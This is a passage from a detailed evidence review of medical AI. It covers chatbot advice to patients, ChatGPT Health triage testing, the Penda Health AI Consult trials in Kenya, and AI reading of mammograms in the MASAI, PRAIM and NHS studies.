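The first loss, of 22 to 30 percentage points, happened when participants described the case. They often left out details because they did not know what information the model needed. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that slight differences in wording could produce very different answers. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that when the researchers read 30 conversations closely, they found incomplete or incorrect descriptions from participants and misleading or false information from the LLMs.

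The second loss was at least as large. A relevant condition had appeared in about two-thirds of the chats, yet only about a third of participants named one afterwards. The replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants had trouble telling them apart. If they had always picked the right suggestion when the model offered it, they would have beaten the control group, who had no assigned chatbot, by 18 to 26 points. Instead, they did significantly worse.

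When choosing what to do, however, all four groups were right about 43% of the time, so the chatbots neither helped nor harmed. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so participants had much less good advice to miss.

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the figures for the models "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. Her criticism is fair for the 94.9%, which is best read as the result with an ideal description, but it does not explain why participants overlooked correct answers on their screens or did worse than the control group.

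The study is also harder to generalise from because its participants were healthy people working from a written scenario and its models are now old. A sick person can feel the symptoms and answer follow-up questions about them, though perhaps while frightened or in pain. A current model might ask better questions, but the doctors who gained nothing from GPT-4 had the same trouble drawing on the model's knowledge, even though they were trained to know which facts matter.

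AMIE's design partly addresses both losses. It leads the interview, so the patient doesn't have to guess what is relevant, and in the Boston study its list of possible diagnoses went to a clinician who could judge it. However, the patients also saw the list, and the study did not test which diagnosis they believed after the chat.

### Advice on urgency

A person at home first has to decide whether to go to hospital. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users. In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and his colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent safety test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in *Nature Medicine*.

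The researchers wrote 60 scenarios, and three doctors used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. The researchers then varied each scenario in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health advised less than emergency care in 52% of responses to emergencies. It also advised seeing a doctor in about 65% of non-urgent cases, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

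It handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma scenario in which ChatGPT Health's own explanation mentioned signs that the patient's breathing was starting to fail, yet its advice was to wait. Its alerts pointing users to a suicide crisis line were also unreliable, appearing more consistently in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described a specific plan for self-harm.

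According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI said at launch that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Gizmodo reported that, after the study, a spokesperson called ChatGPT a work in progress with more safety improvements to come, and pointed out that the researchers had evaluated immediate triage decisions. The disclaimer is a weak defence because so many people use the tool for diagnosis or treatment. The objection about immediate decisions is stronger, because real users can continue the conversation.

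In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that the 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 scenarios. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In each pair, one scenario included test results and the other gave only symptoms. Each scenario had 16 variations, which produced 64 responses in total, 33 of them not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health made this error in 28 of 32 asthma responses but only 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how it handles emergencies in general.

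The test's instructions also required the chatbot to choose one of four letters without asking a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of the four scenarios to six other leading models. With the original instructions, the models underrated the emergency in 17% of responses. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the scenarios in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they used the rewritten scenarios but required a letter.

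The free answers were less alarming than that 50% makes them look. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told patients to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. The graders, also LLMs, had to score only the main recommendation, so they recorded this advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered the advice on these cases safe.

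This is good evidence that the scoring can create apparent failures, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health's failures arose this way. The researchers could not test the product because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. Requiring a letter answer also cannot explain the asthma case, in which the product's explanation described the danger. The critique does not address the crisis-line alerts.

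Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let a model ask questions and receive prewritten answers. This would be fairer to the model, but a scripted patient never forgets to mention a symptom or overlooks the right advice in a long reply, and those errors hurt the Oxford participants' results most.

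## An AI check on clinicians' notes in Kenyan primary care

A randomised trial in Kenya counted how many real patients failed to recover. The trials of doctors with LLMs graded answers to written or simulated cases, and the Boston study of AMIE had no comparison group. The Kenyan trial took place at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi and has built an LLM into its electronic patient records.

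Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, not doctors. After three years of study and one of supervised work, they can diagnose and prescribe independently for patients of any age. Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD.

### From a button to a background check

Penda first tried computer advice in 2019, using fixed decision trees for some common conditions. These helped raise the clinics' adherence to national guidelines but covered too few illnesses. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, a button that sent the clinician's notes to an OpenAI model and returned comments. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Some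 clinicians used it only for difficult cases, and the researchers warn that overconfident clinicians will not ask for help they need.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. In 62% of these visits, the clinician did not change the notes in response to the tool's reply. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of replies. Clinicians at least partly adopted 58% of this advice, but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

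That contrast probably exaggerates the danger. When the researchers re-examined the replies marked as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing an unsuitable treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician can be counted as adopting that kind of advice without changing anything.

The second version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in January 2025, needs no button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

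1. The clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines, and clicks elsewhere.
2. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

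Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to change their decision.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

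Penda had to experiment with when the model ran and what triggered a red alert. In early tests the model ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The first version of the model's instructions also produced too many red alerts about incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed the instructions to stop clinicians from ignoring alerts altogether. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

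### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The published total is 39,849 visits, although the paper's figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. To measure quality, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They used a five-point scale on which the two lowest scores meant a clinically meaningful error.

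In the main period, from March onwards, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%) and treatment errors 13% less common (7 to 18%), both relative reductions. In absolute terms, Korom and colleagues report one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. These figures imply that the raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of records without AI Consult and treatment errors in about 57%.

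Those rates are very high, and UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the university's programme on diagnosis, suggests that they and the unusual way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit. Raters also disagreed often. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two doctors rating the same record scored 0.23 on whether it contained a diagnostic error and 0.22 for treatment errors. Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide differences between groups, so it does not explain the result, but it makes it less clear what counted as an error.

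A more serious limit is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult comments on notes, and clinicians who had it wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in what they recorded rather than in the care they gave.

The benefit also depended on Penda's management. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left about as many serious problems unresolved as those without it, and made 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda then coached individual clinicians, appointed a "champion" in each clinic and showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. By the end, 20% of visits in the AI group had an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% in the other group, where the software ran silently.

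The clinicians seemed to learn as well. The share of visits in which the model's first comment was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. This is the opposite of the loss of skill suspected in the Polish colonoscopy study, though clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the software would not mark red.

Patients did not clearly benefit. When staff telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' own reports can also mislead. Patients given medicines that raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

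OpenAI had a large stake in the study. It makes the model, and its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) states that it funded the research and advised on the tool's development. Its staff also selected the raters and helped to analyse and report the results. Blinded rating and random assignment protect against some kinds of bias, but a finding this favourable needed independent testing.

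### The independent trial

That test began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) published it in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and the health non-profit PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for AI Consult but had no role in the trial. The trial was less independent of Penda, because two of the paper's 15 authors hold stock options in the company.

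The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. This is a cluster-randomised trial, in which each officer's patients form a cluster. If individual patients had been randomised, officers would have had to switch the tool on and off between consultations, and could have applied what they had learned from it to patients they saw without it.

Between April and July, 9,691 patients took part. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians, also blinded, judged each reported event.

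Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The raw odds of failure (the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not) were therefore about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where 1 means no difference. Neither difference was statistically significant.

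### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the analysed patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients there will tend to have a higher overall failure rate even if the tool has no effect.

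Invented numbers for two clinics show how this can reverse a result:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3%) | 16 in 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

Failures are a quarter less common with AI in each clinic but more common overall, because most of the AI group's patients attended the clinic with sicker patients. The trial's statistical model accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. The paper does not explain the reversal, so the uneven spread of patients is the likely but unproven cause.

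The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is still weak evidence of a benefit. The result changes direction with the adjustment, so it depends heavily on the statistical model being right. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this adds little evidence because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What 196 failures can reveal

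The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The paper attributes the trial's limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the rate without AI was 2.0%, as the sample-size calculation had assumed. The main problem was that the assumed effect was too large. Even if every failure came from a treatment error, and failures fell in proportion to errors, the 13% reduction in errors from the earlier study would lower the failure rate only to about 1.7%.

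A trial with the same power and allowance for clustering would need roughly 40,000 patients to detect a true odds ratio of 0.77. Hospitalisation and death were even rarer, occurring in 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these events.

The trial rules out a large benefit. Its estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool, but the researchers had set no non-inferiority margin, and they warn that the lack of a difference does not prove that care with the tool was equally safe.

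### Better notes, the same prescriptions

The clearest gains were in the notes. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and those with AI Consult had higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36) and the treatment plan (1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34). The notes were also more complete. What clinicians did for particular conditions hardly changed:

| | With AI Consult | Without |
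|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who received antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with hypertension | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Malaria medicine given without a positive test | 20% | 24% |
| Children assessed for malnutrition who were diagnosed with it | 38% | 36% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Some groups were small, with only 59 people receiving malaria medicine, but the hypertension comparison covered more than 5,500 adults.

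The model cost about US$0.04 per patient. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with AI Consult. This saving exceeds the model's cost, but the comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

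Clinicians completely rejected only 232 alerts, so outright refusal cannot account for most of the 716 decisions that reviewers found unjustified. In at least 484 of those decisions, clinicians followed the advice in part or in full. They followed only 195 alerts fully, so at least 289 of the unjustified decisions were cases of partial adherence, in which the clinician had usually acted on some of the advice but not enough to satisfy the reviewers.

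Clinicians at Penda more often failed to make full use of good advice than accepted bad advice too readily, which was the problem in the experiments on automation bias. They told Obong'o and colleagues that the button version sometimes recommended medicines not sold in Kenya, and that slow connections delayed replies. In Korom and colleagues' survey, users of the background version complained of too many prompts. The AI group in that study received about 7.5 responses per visit, counting green ones. One user said that the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Njeri told NPR that about half the recommendations help her and that the rest are seldom wrong.

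### Why patients did no better

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. The two studies' figures support this. Raters found treatment errors in more than half the records without AI Consult, while treatment failed in about 2% of patients at largely the same clinics a few weeks later. Most of what the raters called errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, therefore had no consequence that a 14-day follow-up could detect.

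Clinicians' failure to act on the advice probably contributed too. The earlier study's gains grew once Penda began coaching, and the trial added no incentives to act on alerts. In the earlier study, visits were about three minutes longer with the tool, mostly because clinicians were responding to its comments. In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. This would fit with clinicians doing less about the alerts in the trial, though the studies may have timed visits differently.

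Some officers in the comparison group had probably also learned from the tool before the trial. Penda had offered the button version throughout its clinics in 2024 and the background version to half its clinicians until days before the trial began. Anything they retained would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Clinicians using AI Consult did not find or treat more cases of high blood pressure, so a longer follow-up is unlikely to show less of the damage that untreated high blood pressure does over years. Any later benefit would have to come from other conditions, such as anaemia, which AI Consult has flagged in patients who came in with something else.

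It is harder to rule out that the records improved more than the care. The physicians rated the diagnosis and plan from the notes, and clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into those notes, so some of the wording the reviewers approved may have been the model's. Korom and colleagues reported in 2025 that LLMs rating the same kinds of records found a reduction in treatment errors of about 20%, while doctors found 13%, possibly because the tool and the graders were both LLMs. Still, the lower spending on antibiotics suggests that some decisions changed as well as the notes.

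Mild illness and improved notes together best explain the results, and advice that clinicians did not use made a small effect smaller. A more capable model than GPT-4o would not help much with any of these factors, because the reviewers already found nearly all the red alerts appropriate.

Penda may also be a difficult place to show a gain. It audits its clinicians' work and trains them regularly, so they had less room to improve than staff at an ordinary Kenyan clinic. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior researcher, told NPR that he is working to introduce the tool in other countries. Clinics with weaker care might benefit more, but many lack the electronic records and reliable internet that AI Consult needs.

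## AI reading of mammograms in national breast screening

Breast screening involves far more people than the Kenyan trial, which was too small to detect a modest benefit. The UK programme alone screens about 2.1 million women a year, and health authorities record who later develops breast cancer. Screening programmes want AI to take over part of the specialists' reading of mammograms, whereas the AI at Penda commented on clinicians' work.

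### Double reading and where AI fits in

The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Sweden invites them every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Most countries outside the US use double reading, in which two specialists read each mammogram. If they disagree, a third expert or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. This step is called arbitration, and some centres also use it for women whom both readers would recall.

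Fewer than 1% of UK mammograms show signs of cancer, according to a University of Cambridge statement reported by Xinhua, so nearly all the reading consists of confirming that nothing is wrong. Two readers checking the same mammograms still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% in the German programme. The UK also has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028.

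Programmes can save reading time with AI in two main ways:

- **Sorting.** The software scores every mammogram first. One specialist reads the low-scoring ones, and two read the high-scoring ones.
- **Replacing the second reader.** One specialist and the software each give an opinion on every mammogram, and people settle the disagreements at arbitration.

If the software sorts mammograms by risk, a cancer that it scores too low has only one human reader to catch it. If it replaces one of the two specialists, each of its false alarms can trigger an arbitration, which takes longer than an ordinary reading. A programme can also keep both specialists and add the software as an extra check, which may find more cancers but saves little or no work.

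### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested the use of AI to sort mammograms in Sweden's public screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which exclude 19 of the women.

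The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, which implies that about one examination in nine had two readers, or about 111 readings per 100 women instead of 200.

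| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

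Sensitivity was calculated as the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published rates imply 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and 262 and 93 in the other group. Most of the improvement came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

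### What the non-inferiority test showed

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because a method that cuts reading by nearly half might miss more cancers. The investigators set a margin of 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the rate with double reading. The rate with double reading was 1.76 per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000.

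The ratio of the two rates was 0.88. With so few cancers, chance has a large effect on this ratio, and a standard approximation shows how large:

standard error of the logarithm of the ratio ≈ √(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.15

95% confidence interval ≈ 0.88 × e^(±1.96 × 0.15), or about 0.65 to 1.18.

This matches the published interval. The upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, so the AI method narrowly passed. By the same calculation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the limit to 1.21, and the AI method would have failed.

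News reports overstated the result. Allegretto wrote in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%". The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about four out of ten such trials (p = 0.41). Confirming a true reduction of 12% would require a trial of more than a million women.

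The AI group also had fewer of the interval cancers that doctors worry about most, with 75 invasive cancers against 89 and 38 tumours larger than 2 cm against 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and they are too small to show more than the overall rate does. The trial does support the more modest claim that radiologists can do 44% less reading without a large rise in missed cancers, which is the more useful finding for a programme that cannot recruit enough radiologists.

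The MASAI results apply most directly to the version of Transpara used in that trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers.

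### PRAIM, where radiologists chose when to use AI

The German PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but not randomised. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

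Vara's software works inside the program radiologists use to view images. It tags examinations that look clearly normal, which made up about 57% of the total. It also has a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judges one of these normal, the software shows a warning, marks the area and prompts a second look. Because the warning comes after the radiologist's own judgement, it leaves less room for automation bias.

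The safety net showed 2,233 warnings. Radiologists accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women in those cases turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

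The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used it. The "normal" tag was visible in the list of waiting cases, and some radiologists read the tagged cases in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. The AI group therefore contained a larger share of easy, healthy cases (59% tagged normal, compared with 53% in the group read without AI), which made AI look less effective at finding cancer than it was.

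The researchers learned of this habit during the study and changed their analysis plan. They estimated the probability, *e*, that a given pair of readers would use AI on an examination with a given tag. They then weighted each examination read with AI by 1 − *e* and each one read without AI by *e*. Pairs who used AI about half the time contributed most, while pairs who used it on nearly everything contributed little because they had few examinations without AI for comparison.

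This method is sound, but much of the result depends on it. Without adjustment, the gap in detection rates was much smaller, at 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. The unadjusted recall rates were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without it, so the adjustment turned a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. Eisemann and colleagues checked their model with a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero, and found a difference of 0.8%. The confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could not rule out a moderate remaining bias. PRAIM is valuable mainly because it found an increase in detection, as MASAI did, with different software, 119 radiologists and X-ray machines from five manufacturers.

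### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Diagnosing one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry. No test can identify which women have been overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate how often it happens by comparing groups of women.

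In MASAI, screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer interval cancers (those that appear between screening rounds) followed. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would have fallen much further. Most of the other 65 or so must therefore be cancers that the next screening would have found or cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding the first kind sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps.

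Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, and an unknown share of cases never become invasive. In PRAIM, DCIS accounted for most of the increase in cancers detected with AI. Screening found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it, while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Invasive cancers of the most aggressive grade fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern. Eisemann and colleagues raise this concern themselves, but add that some of the DCIS might otherwise have become invasive cancer by the next screening.

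MASAI's results are more reassuring. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and concludes that this suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The trial's figures imply that about 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and 23 were in situ. But the panel's conclusion is premature, because a small invasive tumour that has not spread may also be slow-growing.

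The next round of screening should be a much better test of whether the extra cancers in MASAI were found early or overdiagnosed. If AI found them early, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the other group in that round. If the two groups have about the same number, many of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next round and the long-term rate of advanced cancers. For now, earlier detection is the likelier explanation for most of the extra cancers, but the share that was overdiagnosed is unknown.

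### Google's test on past NHS mammograms

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing software on old mammograms, because they can look up which women later fell ill. Interval cancers are usually found because they cause symptoms, so software that flags one on an earlier mammogram has found a cancer that mattered to the woman's health.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's software on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services, most taken in 2015 and 2016. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. By this strict standard, the software's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. For cancers found at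 the original screening alone, the software's sensitivity was 91.3%.

The software flagged 25% of the women who went on to have an interval cancer, but it marked the exact site of the tumour in only 58% of these women, or about one in seven of all interval cancers. In the rest, it correctly flagged the mammogram but marked the wrong place, where a radiologist would probably have found nothing.

The software did especially well on women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images available for comparison. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and it found about as many cancers or slightly more.

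### When people overrule the software

Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with the software would raise the number of cancers flagged before arbitration by about 18% to 20%. A companion study by Warren and colleagues examined arbitration. They used past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres and excluded 8.7% that the software could not handle, such as those showing breast implants. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules.

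Nearly all the gain disappeared after arbitration. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the software as second reader and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5% respectively. The AI method was non-inferior within a margin of 5 percentage points but did not find significantly more cancers. Before arbitration, the software or the first reader had flagged 32% of the interval cancers. After arbitration, 9% were still marked for recall, compared with 6% for two human readers.

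The arbitrators had overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. Of these, 80 had interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening, which are the hardest to see. The researchers knew the exact site of the tumour in 84 of the 93:

| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The tumour and nothing else | 24 |
| The tumour and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's tumours but not another | 4 |
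| Only the wrong area | 36 |

In the 36 cases in the last row, the arbitrators were right to reject the area they were shown. In the 44 cases in the first two rows, they rejected a mark on a real tumour. If they had accepted those marks, screening would have found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, roughly the gain in PRAIM. But they had no way of knowing which marks were on real tumours, and they correctly dismissed about 74% of the software's 3,124 false alarms.

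Access to earlier images probably explains some of the errors. The arbitrators could compare a woman's mammograms with her previous ones, which were available for three-quarters of the 93 women. The software did not use earlier images, and readers knew this, so they had a reason to trust their own view when a spot had not changed. Warren and colleagues suggest giving the software the earlier images and having it display a confidence level for each mark.

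The number of readings fell by 46%, but the saving in labour was smaller because more women needed arbitration. Their share rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the time saved was 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Some centres let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations, so the extra arbitrations may fall on the scarcest staff.

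### Resetting the threshold at each site

Kelly and colleagues also ran the software silently at 12 London sites for about two months from late 2023. The threshold they had chosen from the older mammograms turned out to be far too low. The table shows the share of women whom the software and the first human reader would have recalled, before and after the researchers reset it:

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
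|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The software told cancers from healthy tissue equally well on the old and the new mammograms, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. But its scores had shifted, so the same threshold flagged many more women. A programme that looked only at the AUC would have missed the problem.

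The researchers attribute the shift to changes over the eight years between the two sets of mammograms, when the sites bought newer X-ray machines, the human readers became more selective, and the mix of patients changed. In the older data, the software already recalled more women on one manufacturer's newer model (10.9%) than on its predecessor (6.3%).

They recalibrate the software in three steps. They first choose a threshold for each service from its own past mammograms. They then run the software for about two weeks and compare its recall rate with the first reader's. Finally, they adjust the threshold, aiming to keep the software's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the reader's and the number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual. After the adjustment, the software met the recall target at the first service, but at the second its recall rate was still more than 5 points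 above the human readers'.

This method is limited because a recall rate measures only how many alarms the software raises, not whether it has begun to miss cancers. The two services found just 73 cancers during the study, too few to measure sensitivity reliably, and interval cancers may take up to three years to appear. A service could therefore restore a normal recall rate by raising the threshold and not learn for years that the software was missing more cancers.

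In practice, recalibration may not happen. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a different product, Mia, on 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Mia's maker recommended recalibrating it first, but the team lacked the time and approvals. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because the X-ray machines' software had changed.

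### Where AI is already in routine use

By 2026 several regions and individual clinics, rather than whole countries, had adopted AI in breast screening without waiting for long-term results. De Vries and colleagues name Denmark's Capital Region, around Copenhagen, which uses it throughout its screening programme, and some clinics in Hungary and the US. With AI, screening in the Danish region found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, while recalls fell by 20.5% and reading workload fell by 33.5%. These figures do not come from a randomised comparison, so other changes could have contributed. The 12 German sites in PRAIM also used a commercial AI product in everyday screening, although each radiologist could decline to use it.

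### The UK's position and the EDITH trial

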